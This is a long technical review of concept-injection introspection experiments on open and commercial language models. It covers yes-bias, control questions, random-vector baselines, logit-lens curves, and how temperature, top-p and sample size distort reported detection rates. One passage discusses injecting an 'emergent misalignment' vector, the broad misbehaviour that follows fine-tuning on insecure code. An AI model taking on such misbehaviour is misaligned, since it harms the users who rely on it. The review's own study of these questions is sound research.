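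Real models sometimes give nearly constant answers even though their graded responses separate the cases. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. No model identified more than 16% of the AI messages as AI-written. Yet the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 ranked an AI message above a human one in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings did so in only 20% to 34% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Laubrock points out that a high threshold can't explain that result, because a threshold applies to all messages alike and can't reverse their order.

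A model can also be biased towards the word "no" itself. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions, for example by asking whether using a tool would be a mistake, so that "no" favoured acting. For three Qwen3.5 models, most of the apparent reluctance to act turned out to be a preference for answering "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues worded all their detection questions so that "yes" reports an injection. Qwen's high threshold could therefore be a reluctance to claim introspection, or partly a habit of answering "no" to strange questions.

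### The grid of prompts

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues varied the question and the background text separately. In the original grid of four by four, they described the injection to Qwen in one of these ways:

- correctly, as a pattern added to its activations;
- incorrectly, as fine-tuning of its weights;
- vaguely, as something that makes a concept "more salient";
- poetically, as an echo that lingers in its processing.

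They combined each description with no document, the document on AI introspection, filler text, or a poetic text about attention. The real injection was always the same. The latest version adds a positive document on another topic and one on human introspection, for a total of 24 combinations.

Their measure is balanced accuracy, the average of P(yes) on injected trials and P(no) on normal ones, for which chance is 50%. When "yes" and "no" share all the probability, balanced accuracy equals 50% plus half the shift in P(yes). The correct description with the introspection document raised P(yes) by 39.1 points, so it scores about 70%. Without a document, the same description scores almost exactly 50%, even if the logits contain information about the injection. Balanced accuracy measures how often a sampled answer would be right, so it depends on the threshold as well as on sensitivity.

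The best result in the original grid was 84%, for the vague question with filler text, which was the combination with the least information about what the researcher had done. In an earlier version of the paper, the vague question scored 75% to 88% and the accurate description scored 40% to 69%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer two explanations. An accurate description may trigger a learned denial that language models have internal states anyone could manipulate, while the vague question may not. Alternatively, Qwen may have better access to what is prominent at the moment than to what somebody did to its activations. They could not determine which explanation was right.

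The vague question, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?", is also easier because it doesn't require a judgment about an intervention. An injected concept may really be salient, so a model could correctly answer "yes" without detecting anything unusual. The 84% is therefore good evidence that the cached concept influences Qwen's answer, but weaker evidence that Qwen detects that a concept was injected. The 39.9% is more direct evidence about detection because that question was about injected thoughts.

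### Control questions

To test whether the injection makes "yes" more likely in general, Vogel kept the first exchange and replaced the question about injected thoughts with each of 16 questions whose answer is plainly "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Average P(yes) rose from 0.001% without injection to 0.005% with "cat" injected and 0.003% with "bread" injected.

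This is negligible in percentage points, but the "cat" figure is a shift of about 1.6 logits, or anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4 given the rounding. That is well below the 5.0 for the detection question with the same document, so a general push towards "yes" could account for some of the effect but not all of it. A question where the probability of "yes" starts at 0.001% is also a very insensitive control, because even a push of 5 logits would raise that probability only to 0.15%.

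Vogel had removed every question to which the model, without an injection, gave "yes" a probability above 1%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included such questions. Their controls contain questions whose answer is clearly "yes" or "no", questions without an agreed answer ("Is a calzone a pizza?"), and four "confusing" questions that Qwen answers unreliably, such as whether most spiders have six legs.

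Under the correct description, the clear questions moved by less than 0.2 points. The confusing ones moved by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they moved more than the detection question. With the introspection document, the detection question moved more than they did, by 39.1 points. The injection has nothing to do with spiders, so it evidently makes Qwen more likely to say "yes" to some questions it is unsure about, and the detection question may be one of them.

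This comparison has the same units problem as before. For a question that starts at 40%, a rise of 25.8 points is a shift of only about 1.1 logits, while the rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of 4.4. The confusing questions show that a general push exists, but the percentages don't show how large it is compared with the effect on detection.

In one experiment the added controls changed the conclusion. Vogel also tested "emergent misalignment", the broad misbehaviour that appears in a model after fine-tuning on insecure code. P(yes) rose from 0.757% to 5.3% when Vogel injected a vector for it, and to 6.0% when the fine-tuned model processed the first exchange. P(yes) hardly changed on the questions with a clear "no" answer, so Vogel, writing on vgel.me, presented this as detection, and an early version of the paper still described both methods as producing detectable shifts. The latest version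 adds the questions without an agreed answer. On these, P(yes) rose by 16.6 points with the vector and 11.9 with the fine-tuned model, compared with 2.0 and 0.8 on the detection questions, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues no longer interpret the result as detection. They note one exception, the poetic question without a document, where the vector raised P(yes) by 32.9 points, compared with 0.7 on the controls.

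### Random vectors of the same length

To test whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced each concept vector with a random one, scaled to the same length at every layer, and repeated the measurement for 16 prompts, nine concepts and ten random seeds. The random vectors raised P(yes) by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. The largest increase from random vectors was 10.9 points, for the vague question with the poetic text, where the concept vectors raised P(yes) by 45.1 points.

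This is strong evidence that the vector's length alone does not explain the effect, but it doesn't show that the content of the concept matters. A random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions overlaps little with the directions that later layers respond to, so it may have little effect on the network. A concept vector comes from the model's own activity and probably changes later computation much more, even at equal length. To separate the effect of content from that of disturbance, a researcher would have to match the vectors by how much they change later activations. Better evidence that content matters comes from a different task, in which Qwen picks the injected concept from a numbered list more often than chance.

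### Llama and a larger Qwen

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, injecting at layers 26 to 53 of 80. An early version used one random seed and 12 prompts per model, while the latest version uses three seeds and all 24 prompts. The accuracies that appear in both versions differ by at most 0.3 points.

In Llama the introspection document had the opposite effect. With the correct description, adding the document reduced balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues attribute this largely to false positives, which rose to 97%. But a model that always answered "yes" would still score 50%. A score of 37.9% implies that P(yes) was only about 73% on injected trials, so after reading the document, Llama was less likely to report an injection when there was one than when there was none.

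As with Laubrock's smallest model, a threshold can't explain the reversed order. Llama's cached states still affected its answer, but in the wrong direction. The injection may lower the probability of whichever answer Llama would otherwise give, which would raise a low P(yes) and lower a very high one. The control questions stayed near chance, which is evidence against a general effect of this kind, though they may be too clear-cut to reveal it.

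At least with these prompts, the larger Qwen model's written answer changes when a concept is injected, so the effect is visible without reading small probabilities. The model scored 88.6% with the correct description and the introspection document, and 96.6% with the incorrect description and the poetic text. A score of 96.6% requires P(yes) to be above 93% with an injection and below 7% without one, so nearly every sampled answer would be right. That score is probably a little high by chance because it is the highest of many, but most prompts that named a mechanism and included a document scored above 80%. The introspection document had no special advantage over the others.

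### P(yes) from layer to layer

Vogel also used the logit lens to see at which layers the 32B model's "yes" arises. The injection ends at layer 42, but P(yes) stays flat until about layer 46 in Vogel's plots. It then rises in two stages. The first, between layers 46 and 52, appears only with the long document and the full injection strength. The second continues to layers 60 to 62 and appears under every prompt, and to a lesser extent in the model without injection. In the last two layers, P(yes) falls steeply in all cases.

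The paper's curves are similar, with the signal starting near layer 48 and peaking at layers 60 to 62, where detection under the best prompts approaches 100% accuracy. Some of the late rise in P(yes) also occurs without an injection, so a high P(yes) at layer 60 is evidence of detection only if it exceeds the value at that layer without one. Vogel tentatively suggests that an earlier mechanism responds to fewer injections but more accurately, and that a later one responds more readily, even when there is nothing to detect. The flat curve before layer 46 doesn't rule out an earlier signal in a form that the lens can't read.

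Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call the final fall an attenuation of the signal, but P(yes) could also fall because the model's threshold for answering "yes" rose. If the logit difference at layer 60 were +3 with an injection and −1 without, and the last layers subtracted 4 from both, the gap in P(yes) would shrink from 68 points to 26. The gap in logits would still be 4, and an outside observer could tell injected trials from the others as well as before. However, the information about which concept Qwen picks from the list drops in the same two layers, and a push against the word "yes" would not affect a choice between digits.

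Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test the effect of altering the late layers, so their curves can't establish the cause. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports such interventions in another open-weight model and traces that model's default "no" to features that an injection partly switches off.

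## When injection pushes every question towards "yes"

The control questions in the Qwen experiment showed that part of the model's shift towards "yes" was general. In some smaller models, the whole shift seems to be general. An injection raises the yes/no logit difference as much on "Is the Earth flat?" as on "Did you detect an injected thought?"

### Equal shifts in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They told the model that a researcher might or might not inject a thought at one short sentence in the prompt, such as "The door opens slowly". They then added a concept vector at the tokens of that sentence, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and read the logits of "YES" and "NO" at the first position of the reply. They tested every combination of ten concepts, ten sentences,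 eight layers and five strengths, for a total of 4,000 runs.

Without an injection, the logit difference was −3.96, a strong preference for "NO". Hahami and colleagues subtracted this baseline from each result and counted anything above zero as detection. By this measure, the model was right 97.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, when they injected at layer 0 with strength 5. At the same strength, accuracy fell to 70.1% at layer 4, 59.0% at layer 8 and close to 50% from layer 16 onwards.

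At the best setting, the average shift was +3.19, which raises the difference from −3.96 to −0.77 and puts P(yes) at about 32%. The typical answer was still "NO" and counted as a detection only after the subtraction, so someone reading the model's replies would not have seen "YES" 97.3% of the time.

Hahami and colleagues then kept the injections and replaced the detection question with factual ones whose answer is "NO", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At layer 0 and strength 5, the logit difference rose by 3.22, slightly more than for the detection question. Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and the detection shift minus the factual shift averaged −0.01. The shift on the factual questions predicted the shift on the detection question to within a few hundredths of a logit. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026),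 in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, report the same correlation over the same 40 settings, which adds little independent confirmation.

"Yes-bias" is an accurate name only for the early layers. From layer 8 onwards, the average shift was slightly negative on both kinds of question, between −0.1 and −0.4. At every layer, the injection moved both kinds of question equally.

Hahami and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to Claude. Lindsey had asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions under injection and found no increase in "yes" answers, so a larger model may behave differently. But Lindsey counted written answers, and a push of this size can leave those unchanged.

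### What a percentage can hide

A push of 3.2 logits multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 25. What this does to the probability depends on where the question starts:

- From −3.96, the baseline of Llama's detection question, the push leads to −0.76, and P(yes) rises from 1.9% to 32%.
- From −12, a plausible value for an absurd factual question, it leads to −8.8, and P(yes) rises from 0.0006% to 0.015%.

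The injection has had exactly the same effect on both questions, but in percentage points the probability of "yes" has moved about 2,000 times as far on the first as on the second. A researcher who compared the percentages would conclude that the effect was specific to detection. Counting written answers is even less sensitive, because a "yes" with a probability of 0.015% appears about once in 6,600 replies.

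In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet (2025) asked Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409, a model with 22 billion parameters, either "Do you detect an injected thought?" or "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" and added a vector for text in capital letters at the last token of the prompt. As the injection strength increased, the logit differences for the two questions rose along similar curves. At a strength of about 6, the model answered "Yes" to the detection question but still answered "No" to the arithmetic question. Taken alone, the answers at that strength would look like a detection with a clean control. Godet found the same effect in smaller Qwen and Llama models, and random vectors also made the model answer "Yes".

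Godet addresses this by comparing logit differences over a range of layers and strengths. This removes the distortion caused by percentages, but the comparison is fair only if the general effect of an injection adds the same amount to the logit difference for every question, which apparently isn't true in many models.

### A constant push or a pull towards zero

Godet suggested that a disturbance does not favour "yes" as such. The yes/no logit difference averages around zero over many questions, so a disturbance that makes the model less sure of its answer will tend to move a strong "no" towards zero, and therefore towards "yes". The same disturbance should move a strong "yes" towards "no".

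The table compares this pull with a constant push. The settings are invented, and both take a question from −3.96 to −0.76.

| Logit difference before | P(yes) before | P(yes) after a push of 3.2 | P(yes) after shrinking the difference by 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.0006% | 0.015% | 9% |
| −3.96 | 1.9% | 32% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 96% | 50% |
| +3.96 | 98.1% | 99.9% | 68% |

Questions whose answer is uncertain or "yes" can distinguish the two, but a detection question that starts at −3.96 can't.

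In the LessWrong post *Introspection or entropy?*, Sridharan (2026) put such questions to 14 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, injecting 50 concepts at seven depths and five strengths. Sridharan scored each model by how far injection moved its answer to the detection question towards "yes", minus how far it moved its answers to factual questions whose correct answer is "no". A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score.

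The average score was +0.013 logits (95% confidence interval −0.138 to +0.163), but scores varied widely between models. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. The near-perfect correlation between the two shifts in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't hold for every model. Sridharan found strong correlations in many models and weaker ones in four, including Qwen-32B.

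If injection pulled logit differences towards zero, these scores would be hard to interpret, because questions that started further from zero would move more. For example, if the detection question started at −2 and the factual questions at −9, an injection that shrank every difference by 40% would move them by 0.8 and 3.6 logits. The score would be 0.8 − 3.6 = −2.8, close to that of Qwen-32B, even though both differences shrank by the same proportion. If the starting values were swapped, the score would be +2.8 and would look like detection. A fairer control would start at about the same logit difference as the detection question.

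Sridharan therefore plotted each question's shift against its baseline and found that questions with a strong "no" moved furthest towards "yes". The next experiment inverted the questions. The factual ones now had the answer "yes" ("Is the Earth round?"). The detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", so a model that notices an injection should answer "no". A constant push would raise the logit difference on the inverted factual questions, while a pull would lower it.

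The difference fell strongly in Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B, as expected from a pull. In Qwen-235B both questions moved towards "no", so the detection result alone would have looked like successful introspection. Other models did not fit the pattern. Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on both questions. Qwen-14B moved towards "no" on the facts but towards "yes" on the detection question, meaning it became more inclined to call an injected trial a control. Mistral-123B moved towards "no" on the detection question and towards "yes" on the facts.

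When Sridharan plotted individual questions by baseline instead of averaging by model, most of the irregularity disappeared, and large differences of either sign tended to shrink. This is good evidence that a pull exists in these models, but weaker evidence for the "entropy" in the post's title. Entropy describes the whole distribution over next tokens, and Sridharan measured only "yes" and "no". The post leaves open whether the rest of the distribution also flattens, and what inside the model would cause it.

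The Llama 3.1 8B results don't fit a pull towards zero very well. Injections at later layers moved the detection question from −3.96 to slightly further from zero. Also, a pull would move the detection and factual questions by the same amount only if their baselines were nearly equal. So injections have a large general effect on yes/no answers in both studies, but the form of the effect differs.

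Some individual cases also fit neither form. A commenter on *Introspection or confusion?* repeated Godet's test on Gemma 2 models with vectors for individual words. With "confusion", the answers to the detection and control questions moved together. With "logic", at strength 2 in the 27B model, the answer to the detection question moved to "yes", while "yes" became less likely than at baseline on the control question. A general push towards "yes" would have made it more likely on both. These are a few selected plots, but they show why averaging over concepts may hide some that behave differently.

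### Asking about the wrong concept

Even if an injection makes "yes" more likely in general, it might do so more when the question names the right concept. Sridharan tested this by telling the models that a thought about "oceans" might have been injected and asking whether they detected one. The injected vector was either the one for "oceans" or one for a mismatched concept, such as "masquerades". For the mismatches, Sridharan used the five concepts whose vectors were least similar to that of the concept in the question.

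No model showed a statistically significant difference between the two cases. This is somewhat surprising, because simple association could have produced one. An "oceans" vector, for example, might make a model more likely to agree with any statement about oceans. In these settings, the vector's content apparently had little effect on the answer.

Sridharan concludes that the models fail two of Lindsey's conditions, internality and metacognitive representation. The result better supports the narrower claim that their "yes" does not depend on which concept was injected. A model that detected a disturbance without identifying its content would also answer "yes" in both cases, and so would a model with a general yes-bias. An effect confined to one or two layers could also go unnoticed in results spanning seven depths and five strengths. Lindsey's results for Opus 4.1 peaked sharply at one layer.

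If "yes" carries no information about the concept, something else must explain why models sometimes go on to name the right one. Sridharan's explanation is "concept leakage". In this account, the disturbance from the injection first makes the model claim a detection. The vector is still active while the model writes the next words, and it makes the injected concept the most likely way to finish the sentence.

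### Finding the injected sentence

A bias towards "yes" doesn't help a model when the answer is a number. Godet's second post, *Introspection via localization* (2025), uses a question of this kind. The prompt lists five neutral sentences, and Godet injects a concept into one of them. The model's reply is prefilled with text that claims a detection and stops just before the sentence number, so the next token is the model's guess. Godet injects the same vector into each of the five sentences in turn, so a model that always answers "3" is right exactly 20% of the time.

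With injection at layer 18 of 62, Gemma 3 27B chose the right sentence in 98% of 50 predictions. Accuracy rose above chance at around one billion parameters and increased with model size. Godet had been sceptical and wrote that the result "has updated me quite a bit".

Hahami and colleagues used almost the same prompt with ten sentences, so chance was 10%. Llama 3.1 8B found the right sentence in 88% of cases at layer 2 and strength 5, and in 65% at layer 4 and strength 8. From layer 11 onwards it did no better than chance. The 88% comes from the best of 77 settings, and accuracy over a wide range of settings is much lower. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, an untrained 8B Llama model averaged 16.8% over the whole grid of settings, although it reached 100% at its best setting.

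Their other task asks which of two sentences received the stronger injection. Each pair of sentences appears twice with the strengths swapped, which cancels any preference for the first or second sentence. At layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time for strengths 3 and 7, and 73% for strengths 2 and 6. Between layers 15 and 30, its accuracy averaged 47%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Hahami and colleagues attribute the advantage of early-layer injection to the time the model needs to turn a disturbance into an answer. In a five-sentence version with injection at layer 2, attention from the last token increased most toward the right sentence in all 32 heads of layer 3. The logit lens gave the right number in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20. An injection at layer 20 leaves the model few layers to produce the answer. The disturbance also fades as it passes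 through the network.

The model's yes/no answers show a general bias but no sign of detection, yet the same model can often point to the injected sentence after an early injection. Godet suggests that the difficulty is in verbalization, because the model seems unwilling to admit that it can introspect. Another explanation is that the yes/no task is harder. In the localization task, the model can compare the altered sentence with nine unaltered ones in the same prompt. To answer a yes/no question about a single sentence, it would need an estimate of what its activations would have been without the injection.

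Godet wrote that high accuracy on this task can't be faked. The model does have to be sensitive to the altered activations, but it need not recognise them as an injected thought. In the comments on *Introspection via localization*, another researcher asked Qwen 2.5 14B which sentence was "abstract", and it picked the injected sentence at least as often as it had with the original question. Godet's vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made the sentence more abstract. When Godet asked which sentence the model preferred, accuracy fell to chance. The model therefore doesn't pick the injected sentence whatever the question, but it may be able to do the task just because that sentence stands out in some way. The test by Rubin and colleagues also suggests this, since a probe could partly locate an injection even in networks with random weights.

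The localization prompts also tell the model that there is an injection to find. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids this by allowing the answer "none". The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers either inject a concept at one of them or do nothing. They tried digits, letters and number words as labels, both in order and shuffled. Averaged over these six versions, Qwen3-4B found the right position on 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B on 44% and Gemma 3 12B on 66%. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. On trials without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time, respectively.

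This is stronger evidence of detection than a shift towards "yes", because the model has to stop answering "none" and also choose the right position. The result still depends on the format. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection, compared with 97% when the labels were letters in order. The researchers also kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test. Random vectors of the same length scored below chance, but "none" counts as an error on injected trials, so a model that ignored the vectors would also score below chance. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model could not have located them if forced to choose.

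### Removing the steering before the question

In the comments on *Introspection or entropy?*, Vogel replied that Sridharan had run a different experiment. Sridharan's code adds the vector at every position after the injection point, including the model's answer. Vogel and colleagues add it only to an earlier part of the conversation and remove it before asking the question. According to Vogel, steering during the answer introduces a lot of noise unrelated to the concept and makes it impossible to tell whether the model has identified the concept or is just being pushed to say its name.

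The reply succeeds for naming the concept. Concept leakage needs an active vector, and in the cache protocol no vector is active when the model answers. Even an active vector that pushed the model towards the word "truth" wouldn't produce the right digit when the answer is a number from a shuffled list. vgel and colleagues regard both this shuffled-list test and Godet's localization as resistant to a general steering bias.

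Removing the vector before a yes/no answer is not enough to prevent the bias, because the altered cache can still affect the answer. The main text of *Detecting the Disturbance* describes injecting only at the tokens of the sentence, well before the answer, yet answers to the detection and factual questions still shifted equally towards "yes". The appendix mentions this restriction only for the localization and strength tasks, so the yes/no runs may not have used it. If they did, a general bias can persist without any steering during the answer.

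The case for detection in Qwen therefore rests on the control questions, and Sridharan objects to these because they use probabilities. The objection is right about questions with an obvious "no", where P(yes) starts so low that even a large constant push would barely change it. It matters less for the questions without an agreed answer, where P(yes) starts at around 50% on average. A constant push of 4.4 logits, the average shift on the detection question with the introspection document, would take a question from 50% to 99%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that these questions moved by at most 8 points with the correct description of the injection. Some of them could start close to 0% or 100%, where a push would change the probability less, but a constant push of that size still looks unlikely.

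A uniform pull towards zero fits no better. To move the detection question from −4.8 to −0.4, it would have to remove about 92% of the difference. The same pull would raise an initial P(yes) of 0.001% on another question to more than 25%, but Vogel measured 0.005%. A pull towards zero also can't raise P(yes) above 50% if it starts below that, yet in Vogel's search over layers, "bread" reached 73% from a baseline below 1%.

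Injection may still mainly change answers the model is unsure about, as the shifts on the confusing questions suggest. Better controls would be questions that are as strange as the one about injected thoughts and have matching baselines, but whose answer doesn't depend on the injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* comes closer to this by asking a steered model about a thought injected into another model.

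Sridharan's results are good evidence that "yes" alone can't establish detection in many open models when steering stays on. They don't show what the same models would do under the cache protocol. The experiments behind the negative score for Qwen-32B and Vogel's positive result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used different vectors, strengths, prompts and injection timing, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Running both protocols on one model, with the same vectors and controls matched by logit difference, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the steering itself.

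## How temperature, truncation and sample size change a sampled result

Studies use different settings to sample a model's replies from its token probabilities, and these settings can produce very different detection rates from the same probabilities. Lindsey sampled Claude's replies at temperature 1. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also uses temperature 1 but keeps only the 50 most probable tokens at each step. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, which repeats Lindsey's test on two large open models, uses temperature 0.7 and two kinds of truncation.

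With no document, Qwen's average P(yes) was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The calculations below use these averages as a test case, treating them as exact and assuming that P(yes) and P(no) add up to 100%.

### Greedy decoding and temperature

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives "no" on every trial in both conditions, however often the experimenter repeats them. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, notes that at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, reading the generated token always gives the same answer as taking the option with the highest probability.

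Greedy decoding can exaggerate a difference as well as hide one. With the introspection document, P(yes) was 53.1% for "cat" and 20.2% for "bread", but the greedy answer would always be "yes" for "cat" and "no" for "bread".

Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax:

P(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) describes dividing the logits by a temperature T as a common way to shape the distribution, and credits the method to work from 1985. For a yes-or-no answer, this raises the odds of "yes" to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds and a temperature of 2 takes their square root. The figures on vgel.me are for temperature 1, which leaves the logits unchanged.

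| Setting | P(yes), no injection | P(yes), injection | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.0004% | 0.0009% | 0.0005 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.014% | 0.025% | 0.011 |
| T = 1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| T = 2 | 4.3% | 5.2% | 0.9 |

The injection makes "yes" more likely at every temperature above zero. The difference in probability is about 1,800 times as large at T = 2 as at T = 0.5, but the factor by which the injection multiplies the odds of "yes" falls from 2.25 at T = 0.5 to 1.2 at T = 2.

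A high temperature can therefore make a faint signal visible, but in a real vocabulary it also makes unrelated tokens more likely. Suppose 1,000 other tokens each had a probability of one in a million at T = 1, or 0.1% in total. At T = 2 they would make up almost half of all draws, and many replies would start with nonsense.

### Top-k and top-p truncation

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

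Top-k makes little difference to a yes/no answer. If "no" has a probability of 99.7% and "yes" has 0.3%, "yes" still ranks second, so a k of 20 or 50 keeps it. But top-p can remove "yes" completely. With p = 0.8, it keeps only "no", because the probability of "no" already exceeds 0.8.

The replication combines T = 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, top-p removes "yes" whenever "no" has at least 80% of the rescaled probability, or odds of at least 4 to 1. At temperature 1, those odds would be 4^0.7 ≈ 2.64 to 1, which is a P(yes) of 27.5%. If the model is choosing only between "yes" and "no", it always answers "no" below that value. Just above it, the model answers "yes" on about 20% of trials, because that is the rescaled probability of "yes" at the threshold. Above 72.5%, top-p removes "no" and the model always answers "yes".

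Under these settings, Qwen with the introspection document would never report "bread", even though P(yes) for "bread" is 20.2%, and would report "cat" on about 54% of trials. Truncation also hides false positives, so a model that gave "yes" a probability of 25% on control trials would have a sampled false positive rate of zero.

The 27.5% threshold strictly applies only when the model has to choose between "yes" and "no". In the replication, the model answered in free text, so it could still claim a detection at many later points in its reply.

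### How many samples a small shift needs

Researchers without access to the logits can estimate P(yes) by sampling N replies, counting the n that say "yes" and dividing n by N. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) describes this as the easiest method for people to interpret, but warns that sampling can miss nuances in the underlying distribution. How many samples it takes to tell two conditions apart follows from a standard formula:

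N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. For 0.2% and 0.3%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.00499 / 0.000001, or about 39,000 samples per condition. On average, that many replies would include 78 "yes" answers without an injection and 117 with one.

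The number of samples needed for individual concepts varies widely around this figure. For "cat", which raised P(yes) from 0.150% to 0.522%, about 3,800 samples per condition would be enough. "Bread", which raised it to only 0.193%, would need about 145,000. With the document, where P(yes) averages 0.8% and 39.9% in the two conditions, the formula gives 13, although it is unreliable for such small samples. vgel and colleagues say they read probabilities because detecting shifts of tenths of a percent by sampling would need "thousands or tens of thousands of samples" per condition.

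Lowering the temperature increases the number of samples needed to tell the two averages apart, to about 250,000 at T = 0.7 and 4 million at T = 0.5. With greedy decoding or top-p 0.8, no number of samples is enough, because the model always answers "no" in both conditions.

Small samples can still work for other purposes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model derives from another. It estimated next-token probabilities from up to 16 samples per prompt, and their ranking correlated highly with the true ranking. That test combines evidence from many prompts whose probabilities differ widely. But if the probability of "yes" is 0.2% in one condition and 0.3% in the other, 16 samples from either condition would contain no "yes" at least 95% of the time.

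Published detection rates are much higher than 0.3%, but they also have sampling error. Lindsey's 20% detection rate for Opus 4.1 comes from 50 trials and has a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. The 18% rate from the prompt that let Claude discuss any concept is well within this range, so the two results can't show whether changing the prompt had a small effect.

Drawing more samples from one prompt reduces only the random sampling error. It doesn't show how the result would change with a different wording, and changing the wording moved Qwen's baseline by several logits. An experimenter who can read the logits gets the probability for a given prompt in a single run, and can use the saved computation to test more prompts and concepts.

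### What zero false positives can rule out

If none of n control trials gives a false positive, the true rate may still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The replication found no false positives in 30 controls for Qwen3-235B and 50 for Llama 3.1 405B, which puts the upper limits on their false positive rates at 9.5% and 5.8%. The 100 controls in Lindsey's experiment also had none, for a limit of 3.0%. Lowering the limit to 0.2%, the baseline in the test case, would take about 1,500 controls with no false positives.

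Having only 30 control trials matters when the detection rate is low. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed detection in 53.9% of coherent replies to an injection, far above any false positive rate consistent with the controls. At its weakest layer, the rate was 3.6%. That estimate is fairly precise because it comes from thousands of injected trials, but 30 controls are too few to show that the false positive rate is below 3.6%.

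The same limit applies to missed detections. In the *Mechanisms* experiments, Gemma 3 27B reported "silk" in none of 100 injected trials, so its true detection rate for that concept could still be as high as 3%.

These limits also hold only if the controls are independent draws from the conditions the researcher cares about. Thirty greedy runs of one prompt produce the same reply 30 times, so they count as one observation. Random sampling can vary the replies, but resampling the same prompts doesn't test other prompts. For example, the 0% false positive rate in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* applies only to prompts numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10". Some numbers outside that range triggered false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma claim to detect a thought about apples.

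### First tokens and written answers

P(yes) at the first position predicts the written answer only if the model answers there, and in free text it often doesn't. For example, after an injection of "chocolate", Gemma replied, "Oh... oh wow. Okay. Yes. I detect something." This reply clearly claims detection, but "yes" was presumably not the most probable first token.

The probability that a reply claims detection is a sum over all possible first tokens t:

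P(claim) = Σ P(t) × P(claim | t)

In the test case, "yes" contributes at most 0.3% to this sum. If 1% of the replies that began with "no" later changed to "yes", they would add another 1%, more than three times as much. Even an exact measurement of the first token's probability can therefore miss most of the claims in the text.

In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues gave six chat models multiple-choice questions and compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the written answer. On opinion questions, the two differed in up to 66% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13% for the 70B version. Many written answers opened with "Sure" or refused to choose. On factual questions, mismatch rates ranged from 9% for Mixtral to 51% for Llama 2 7B, whose accuracy was 41.0% when scored by its written answers and 34.9% when scored by its first token.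 The larger models did better, but all six are old, and the results may not carry over to yes-or-no questions.

More recent evidence is closer to the detection question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models, including some from October 2026, about everyday choices and told them to reply with only "Yes" or "No". At temperature 1, 88% of the replies were a single word. A human coder read 150 of the longer replies without knowing which version of the question each one answered. The coder could classify 145 of them, and in 143 of those the first word correctly showed whether the model agreed.

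A first word of "no" was much less informative, because the coder read 24 of 47 longer replies that opened with "no" as refusals or as "it depends". Parikh therefore analyses only the rate of agreement. In a concept injection test, a "no" could mean that the model detected nothing or that it denies having thoughts at all. Parikh's figures support using a short answer in place of a longer one, but they concern the sampled first word, so they don't show how accurately small probabilities predict rare answers.

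When a model doesn't have to answer immediately, its choice of first token may be mostly stylistic. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 99.5% on school maths problems. Forcing the model to start with less likely tokens, down to the twentieth most likely (about 0.00003%), hardly changed the share of correct final answers, but in the base model that share fell from 70% to 55%. A first token with a very high probability can therefore carry almost no information about the final answer. This is less of a concern when the first token is itself "yes" or "no".

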